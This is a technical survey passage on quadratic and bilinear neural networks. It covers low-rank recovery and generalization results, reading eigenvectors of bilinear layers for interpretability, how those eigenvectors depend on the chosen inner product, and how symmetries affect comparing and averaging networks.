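With fixed output weights, theory and experiments can describe in detail which M a quadratic network learns. In an early result on training without any penalty, Li and colleagues consider an unknown n×n matrix of rank r without negative eigenvalues. The training data are about n·r² random linear measurements of it, up to logarithmic factors. They write M as UU^T, where U has n² entries, far more than there are measurements. Many choices of U fit the data but give the wrong matrix. They prove that gradient descent starting from αB, where B is any orthogonal matrix and α is small, still recovers the right one, with an error that depends on α and not on the number of parameters.

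Small starting weights help because strong directions grow first. If the loss is the squared distance between M and a target, a tiny positive neuron's component along a target eigenvector with eigenvalue μ grows like e^(4μt). By the time the component for μ = 4 has grown a thousandfold, the one for μ = 1 has grown only 5.6-fold. Li and colleagues prove that the weights also stay close to the lowest rank that can fit the data when measurements are limited. In their experiments, gradient descent on the factored form generalized better than gradient descent directly on the matrix entries with a projection that removes negative eigenvalues.

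The proof also shows that the final neurons keep the rotation B of the starting weights. Each step multiplies U on the left by a matrix that depends only on UU^T, while B is a factor on the right, so training leaves B unchanged.

For quadratic networks with all output weights equal to 1, Li and colleagues prove a similar theorem for normally distributed inputs and noiseless labels. It needs more examples, about n·r⁵κ⁶, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the target matrix. It also needs a modified form of gradient descent, because measurements of the form x^T M x do not preserve the sizes of low-rank matrices as well as general random measurements do.

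Erba and colleagues study training with weight decay and noisy labels. The labels come from a target network of r neurons with quadratic activation. The trained network has at least as many neurons as inputs, all with the same positive output weight. They subtract each neuron's average output. For Gaussian inputs, they derive exact equations for the training and test error at every global minimum, in the limit where the number of inputs n is large and the number of examples N is proportional to n². A result of Arjevani and colleagues about such wide layers implies that if gradient descent converges to a minimum, that minimum is global.

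Beyond n neurons, the width makes no difference as long as the decay strength is adjusted to match. The equations also predict the singular values of W, which rotating the neurons does not change, but they predict nothing about individual neurons. In simulations with 300 inputs, the test error of gradient descent closely followed the theory.

The results show how much the nuclear norm helps when the labels contain no noise. Take 1000 inputs and a target of 10 neurons. For targets with random weights, the formulas of Erba and colleagues give roughly:

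| Quantity | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Weights in a trained network with 1000 neurons | 1,000,000 |
| Independent entries of M | 500,500 |
| Examples after which only the correct M, among matrices without negative eigenvalues, fits the data | 255,000 |
| Examples after which training with very weak decay finds the correct M | 30,000 |

With between 30,000 and 255,000 examples, many matrices fit the data perfectly, and the correct one has the smallest nuclear norm. The 255,000 figure comes from the formula 3nr, which holds when the target has far fewer neurons than inputs.

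If the network has at least n neurons with positive output weights and at least n with negative ones, M can have negative eigenvalues. In an example with noisy labels, the test error of such a network trained with very weak weight decay peaks sharply near n²/2 training examples, about the number of independent entries of M.

These results leave out networks with fewer neurons than inputs. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) adds that case. A width of m < n limits the rank of M to m, while weight decay still penalizes its trace. The i-th largest eigenvalue of the paper's target matrix is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ > 1/2, so a few directions are strong and many are weak.

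In a narrow network, the error comes mainly from the directions it has no neurons for. The sum of their squared eigenvalues falls like m^(1−2γ), and the test error falls at the same rate. For γ = 1.25, doubling the width cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8. With weak decay and noisy labels, further neurons eventually start to fit the noise, which adds an error proportional to m·n/N. The two errors balance at a width of about

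m ≈ (N/n)^(1/(2γ)),

up to a constant factor. For γ = 1.25 and 1000 examples per input, this is about 16 neurons. Girardin and colleagues find that a well-chosen width can reach the best possible rate at which the error falls with more data. So can a well-chosen decay strength, if the network is wide enough.

Pruning after training reaches the same rate when decay is weak. Girardin and colleagues train a network with n neurons and then keep only the largest eigenvalues of M, which is different from deleting the smallest neurons. In the 45-degree version of 4x₁² + x₂², both neurons have size 2.5, so deleting either one removes a term of size 2.5 from M, while dropping the smaller eigenvalue removes only a term of size 1.

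The evidence for narrow networks is weaker than for wide ones, because the rank limit makes the problem non-convex and the proof of Erba and colleagues does not apply. Girardin and colleagues use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers without a proof. Their predictions match simulations with 400 and 800 inputs and, in the appropriate limit, agree with a separate analysis of gradient flow. All these simulations use Gaussian inputs, quadratic targets, and networks with one hidden layer and one output. Girardin and colleagues do not claim that their exponents apply to realistic deep networks.

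## What to read off the weights in place of neurons

Pruning by eigenvalues works on a quadratic network because the network's function determines M but not the neurons that produce it. For the same reason, M is a better guide than the individual neurons to understanding the network from its weights. The object that takes the place of M depends on the layer.

### A procedure for one layer

Start by dropping neurons whose input or output weights are all zero. Then rescale every remaining neuron so that its input vector has length 1, and multiply its output vector by ‖w‖^d to compensate. For squared neurons, the length of the new output vector is the invariant size ‖w‖²·‖a‖. Neurons that now have the same input vector can merge, with their output vectors added. Squares can also merge when their input vectors are opposite, but squared ReLU neurons cannot. If the layer has biases, those have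 to match too. After that, the type of layer decides what to read:

| Layer | What to read |
|---|---|
| squared or bilinear, one output | M, through its rank, its signature and its eigenvectors for a stated inner product |
| squared, several outputs, linearly independent input vectors, no parallel output vectors | every neuron, through its direction up to sign and its rescaled output vector |
| the same, but with some parallel output vectors | for each cluster, the shared output direction, the cluster's own matrix and the subspace it spans |
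| squared, more neurons than inputs | the matrix of each output direction of interest, and single neurons only if a uniqueness theorem covers the layer |
| degree 3 or more, below the width limits | every neuron |
| squared ReLU | every neuron, through its direction, b/‖w‖ and ‖w‖²a |

The last row assumes that the data lie on both sides of each neuron's hyperplane. Squared ReLU neurons that are active on all the data belong in the rows for plain squares.

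In the earlier layer with outputs x₁² + 2x₂² + x₃² and 2x₁² + 4x₂², two neurons form a cluster because their output vectors, (1, 2) and (2, 4), are parallel. Together they contribute (1, 2)·(x₁² + 2x₂²), so the cluster has the matrix diag(1, 2, 0), the signature (2, 0) and the x₁x₂ plane as its subspace. The two-matrix recovery finds the cluster without any knowledge of the neurons, since M₁⁻¹M₂ = diag(2, 2, 0) and the plane is the eigenspace of the repeated eigenvalue 2. The third neuron shares its output direction with no other neuron, so we can read it directly.

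With one output, the rank of M is the number of independent linear functions of the input that affect the output. Moving the input along a direction that M sends to zero does not change the output. The signature determines whether the output can take both signs. Neither the rank nor the signature depends on the units of the inputs, because an invertible change of coordinates A turns M into A^T M A, which has the same rank and signature. However, a trained matrix almost always has full rank, so in practice one counts the eigenvalues that are large enough to matter, and that count depends on the units. In x₁² + 0.01x₂², for example, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100, but the two terms contribute about equally if x₂ is typically ten times as large as x₁.

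If the neurons have biases, the function also has a linear part. When M is invertible, there is exactly one input x₀ at which the gradient is zero, and

f(x) = (x − x₀)^T M (x − x₀) + f(x₀).

The earlier network (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 2)² + 5 has x₀ = (−1, 2) and f(x₀) = 5. The function determines M, x₀ and f(x₀), but not the bias of any single neuron.

If a matrix has one positive eigenvalue, one negative eigenvalue and no other nonzero ones, its function is a single bilinear unit (p·x)(q·x) whose directions p and q are unique. These directions are better to read than eigenvectors because they don't depend on a choice of inner product. The same goes for the units of a wider bilinear layer when the parallel-output rule fixes them.

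### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

For a matrix of higher rank, the usual tool is the eigendecomposition

x^T M x = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where the vectors v_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. This is one of the equivalent networks, the one with perpendicular neurons. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned it into a method for bilinear layers, which compute P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

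The method starts from a direction u in the output space, for example the vector a classifier uses to score one class. The output along u is the sum of c_i(w_i·x)(v_i·x) over the hidden units, where c = P^T u. This sum equals x^T Q x, where Q is the symmetric part of the sum of the matrices c_i·w_i·v_i^T. Keeping only the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best rank-k approximation of Q.

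Transformers perform nearly as well with bilinear layers as with SwiGLU layers. In a six-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers. With SwiGLU, the loss was 1.321 after the same amount of data and 1.336 after the same training time. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing the nonlinearity from its SwiGLU layers during 400 million tokens of further training. This raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with ordinary further training.

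Their image models, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), consist of a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a classification head. For the digit 5, few of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The two leading positive eigenvectors respond to the digit's horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to its bottom part. On clothing, the leading eigenvectors detect edges such as the gap between trouser legs. A handful of eigenvectors per digit keeps accuracy within 0.01 per cent of the full model's. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that ten eigenvectors per digit kept it within 1 per cent.

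The leading eigenvectors were also stable across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between models of the same size. Adding noise to the input images during training removed a dependence on stray pixels at the edge. Weight decay barely changed the eigenvectors but reduced the number of important eigenvalues, which fits its bias toward low-rank matrices.

Pearce and colleagues tested eigenvectors on a problem with a known answer. It came from a public challenge to work out, from a trained network, how its training images had been labelled. An image was labelled "true" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear network with biases on the same classification task. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the eigenvector matched the hidden picture. Squaring suits this rule because it gives the same output for a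 pattern and its negative. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which is not bilinear. The test is also easy, because a rank-one matrix determines its direction without any assumption that the neurons are perpendicular.

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained transformers with bilinear layers. The smallest has 33 million weights and was trained on simple children's stories. The team took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active "features" out of a long list. One output feature, which they selected by hand as an example, activates after negations such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When the feature is active, these two terms alone correlate with its activation at 0.66, and at 0.76 for large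 values.

The two-factor reading makes this example simpler. With a and b for the inner products of the input with the two eigenvectors,

0.62a² − 0.66b² = (0.79a − 0.81b)(0.79a + 0.81b).

The two factors are almost perpendicular, at 92 degrees. Pearce and colleagues found that sentiment features and negation features interact strongly with each other and hardly at all with themselves. A product of two linear functions can have this pattern only if one factor responds to sentiment and the other to negation, whereas each eigenvector responds to both.

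Across the output features of three language models, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, again counting only inputs where the feature is active. With two eigenvectors, most features exceeded 0.75. These numbers depend on the autoencoder as well as the layer. In one test on a model with 335 million weights, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation may therefore come from a poor output direction rather than a complicated computation.

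An eigenvector can still be hard to interpret on its own. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most strongly to pictures of 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 shows 1s with one slant in its positive part and 1s with a different slant in its negative part. Pearce and colleagues say that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning, and they expect the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular to do more harm when many eigenvalues are large.

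### What the eigenvectors depend on

Equal eigenvalues leave the eigenvectors undetermined, and nearly equal ones make them unstable, as in the layer with almost parallel output vectors. If two eigenvalues differ by g and an error adds δ to the off-diagonal entry between their eigenvectors, the eigenvectors turn by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2δ/g. The eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66 have similar absolute values but differ by 1.28, so an error of 0.05 turns their eigenvectors by only about 2 degrees. For a small gap, as for a cluster, the remedy is to read the subspace that the eigenvectors span together.

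The second problem is that real features need not be perpendicular. In the earlier layer with neurons (1, 0) and (1, 1), the eigenvectors of the first output's matrix match neither neuron. If the layer has only that output, the eigenvectors miss nothing, because the function does not single out these two neurons. Adding the second output does single them out, but decomposing each output's matrix separately loses that information.

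An image model for ten digits has ten such matrices. Pearce and colleagues also analyze all outputs together, using a singular value decomposition of the whole array. On MNIST, the leading output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. But this method makes the output directions perpendicular as well. They suggest sparse dictionary learning, which does not require perpendicular directions, as a possible alternative.

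A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same quadratic form to all ten scores changes every matrix but doesn't affect the probabilities. To explain the probabilities, one should therefore first subtract the average of the ten matrices or compare two classes at a time. Pearce and colleagues used the difference between the two class scores for the hidden-picture task, but for the digits they used the direction of each class by itself.

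The most basic objection is that the most important direction depends on the units of the input. The function x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² has the top eigenvector (1, 1), so its leading term depends on x₁ + x₂. If we measure x₂ in units twice as large, so that x₂ = 2y, the function becomes x₁² + 2x₁y + 4y², with the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 4]] and the top eigenvector (1, 3.30). Since 3.30y is 1.65x₂, the leading term of the same function now depends on x₁ + 1.65x₂.

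This dependence has no limit other than the one that applies to neurons. Take any squared layer with as many neurons as inputs and an invertible W, and choose a diagonal matrix D with distinct positive entries. The matrix C = W⁻¹D(W⁻¹)^T defines an inner product u^T C v, and because WCW^T = D, the neurons are perpendicular in it. With M = W^T S W, we get

M C W^T = W^T S D,

so every neuron is an eigenvector of MC. Any of the equivalent sets of neurons is therefore the set of eigenvectors for some inner product, and choosing an inner product amounts to choosing the neurons.

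The ordinary inner product is especially hard to justify inside a network. If a linear embedding E comes before the bilinear layer, with no normalization in between, replacing E by AE and Q by (A⁻¹)^T QA⁻¹ preserves the function for any invertible A. The eigenvectors of Q, translated back into pixels, usually change unless A is orthogonal. The pixel matrix E^T QE does not change, so its eigenvectors are safer to use for such a model. They still depend on how we scale the pixels, but pixels at least share a natural unit. A bias has no natural unit, because replacing the usual extra input of 1 with an input of 2 and half the weight gives the same function but different eigenvectors.

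### Choosing the inner product from the data

One reply is to let the data set the scale. Let C be the average of xx^T over the inputs, and look for vectors w that satisfy

M C w = λw, with w_i^T C w_i = 1 and w_i^T C w_j = 0 for i ≠ j.

The function is still the sum of the terms λ_i(w_i·x)², but now each w_i·x has a mean square of 1, and the average product of any two of them is zero. So λ_i is the average contribution of term i to the output, and the λ_i add up to the average output. A change of units changes M, C and the vectors w_i, but none of the terms.

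For x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², suppose that x₁ has mean square 1, x₂ has mean square 4 and their average product is 0. The eigenvalues λ_i are 4.30 and 0.70, which add up to the average output, 5. The leading term depends on x₁ + 1.65x₂, whatever units we measure the inputs in. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, keeping only the k terms with the largest |λ_i| gives the rank-k approximation whose error has the smallest variance.

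This choice has drawbacks. It needs data, while Pearce and colleagues want to read weights partly because methods that depend on a dataset can fail on unusual inputs. A different dataset gives different directions. Eigenvalues can still be tied. If two real features tend to occur together, the method mixes them, because it requires the terms to be uncorrelated in this sense.

Another argument for the ordinary inner product comes from weight decay. When weight decay applies to both sets of weights, the equivalent network with the smallest penalty has the ordinary eigenvectors as its neurons, so for a network trained this way they reflect the training objective. However, weight decay favors this network only weakly, and a small penalty does not make a direction meaningful. A direction that stays near the top under both inner products is better evidence than one that appears under only one.

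### Neurons against rotated directions

In 2022, Godfrey and colleagues tested whether neurons are easier to interpret than mixtures of neurons. They used network dissection, which compares a unit's responses to images with a fixed list of visual concepts and counts the units that match one. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations in steps, from no rotation to the full one, and repeated the count at each step. In ResNet-50, a standard image network that applies ReLU at the point they examined, the count fell as the rotation increased.

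They then examined two networks without an activation function at that point. Under rotation, the number of matching units stayed level in a ResNet-50 retrained without the ReLU and rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design. Both networks had far fewer matching units than the standard one in any basis, so there was less of an advantage to lose. The list of concepts was also fixed in advance, and testing random rotations gives little information about deliberately chosen directions, such as eigenvectors.

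In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a small image network just before its ReLU, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. When the transformation only reordered the neurons and rescaled them by positive factors, the network regained most of its accuracy. When it was a random rotation, the network stayed much further below its original accuracy. ReLU therefore ties a layer's information to its particular neurons, and later layers cannot undo a rotation. A squared layer with one output and equal output weights needs no retraining after such a rotation, because its output stays the same. The experiments are early evidence that individual ReLU neurons are worth interpreting, but they included no quadratic activations, so the question remains open for squared neurons.

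### Comparing two networks by their activations

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by their responses to the same inputs. Within each system, they take the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. They then use the correlation between the two resulting tables to measure how similar the systems are.

With squared neurons, the similarity between two inputs' hidden activations can change completely while the function stays the same. In the example x₁² + x₂², the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have identical hidden activations when the neurons lie along the axes. After the 45-degree rotation, their hidden activations have inner product 0.

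Theiss, Saxe and colleagues study this problem mainly for ReLU and similar activations in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). They trained networks with two ReLU neurons on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and found six distinct solutions. Some wider networks that computed exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated tables, and some that computed different functions had highly correlated ones.

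The simplest mechanism uses a neuron with zero output weights. It has no effect on the output, but its activations still count in the table. Scaling up its input weights lets it dominate the comparison. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference table grows with width until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function. If the number of inputs is at most the input dimension plus one, the limit is generically the whole range from −1 to 1. For ten such inputs, reaching it takes at most 44 neurons beyond the minimum.

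As a remedy, they suggest choosing, among equivalent ReLU networks, one with the smallest sum of squared weights. All such networks have the same table if the layer is wide enough and the neurons' output and input vectors satisfy a linear independence condition. Idle neurons disappear, and each remaining neuron counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

This remedy does not work for plain squares. The list of symmetries that Theiss and colleagues use contains no rotations among squared neurons, and they do not claim that it covers the whole fiber. For x₁² + x₂², every rotation has the same smallest sum of squared weights, so the rule does not distinguish between the two tables above. Their alternative rule, which minimizes the squared activations plus the squared output weights, does distinguish between them, but the result depends on the test inputs. It selects neurons along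 the axes for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), and neurons along the diagonals for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

A better comparison for a single-output squared layer uses the numbers before squaring. Rescale the neurons so that every output weight is +1 or −1, and multiply the values w_i·x and w_i·y with that sign before adding them up. The total is

x^T M y = ½(f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)),

which the function determines. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) it is 0 in both versions of the network. When all output weights are positive, this is the ordinary inner product of the pre-squaring values, and standard similarity measures that ignore rotations are suitable. With mixed signs, the ordinary inner product is unreliable because hyperbolic rotations can make it arbitrarily large.

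For ReLU, squared ReLU and squared layers with unique neurons, a comparison should allow only reordering and rescaling. Godfrey and colleagues tried this on 32 pairs of small image networks with about 91 per cent accuracy, joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a map that could only reorder and positively rescale neurons. Accuracy fell by less than about ten percentage points at all but one of the layers. With an arbitrary linear map it fell by almost nothing, so reordering and rescaling explain much of the difference between two training runs, but not all of it.

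Reordering also matters when two networks are averaged. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study when the same neuron takes on the same role in independent training runs. They call this neuron identifiability, and it differs from being able to recover the weights from the function. Their networks are designed to break the reordering symmetry, for instance by fixing some weights at values that all runs share.

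Removing some connections by fixing their weights at zero broke the symmetry in the weights, but averaging two trained networks without first matching their neurons still gave poor accuracy. When the fixed weights were instead large and random, the neurons of two runs matched almost as well in their original order as in the best order, and averaging worked well for fully connected networks and to some degree for ResNets.

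The number of independent directions in the data also matters. Bürgin and colleagues varied it for a layer of 64 neurons. At the midpoint between two networks with large fixed weights, accuracy dropped by 46.4 percentage points for 2 directions, 15.7 for 8 and 6.1 for 32. When the data vary in few directions, many neurons can replace one another with little change in the output, even if their connections differ. Similarly, only M's values on the directions that occur in the data affect the outputs there.

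Their theory covers ReLU and squared ReLU, whose values at s and −s together determine s, but excludes the plain square, which gives the same value at both. For plain squares with one output, matching neurons one to one is the wrong operation. Averaging the weights of the two versions of x₁² + x₂² gives 0.85(x₁² + x₂²), and reordering neurons or flipping their signs doesn't improve this, because every neuron of one network is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other. With many neurons and a random rotation between the networks, averaging the weights keeps only about half of M. Rotating one network's neurons to fit the other's before averaging preserves all of M.
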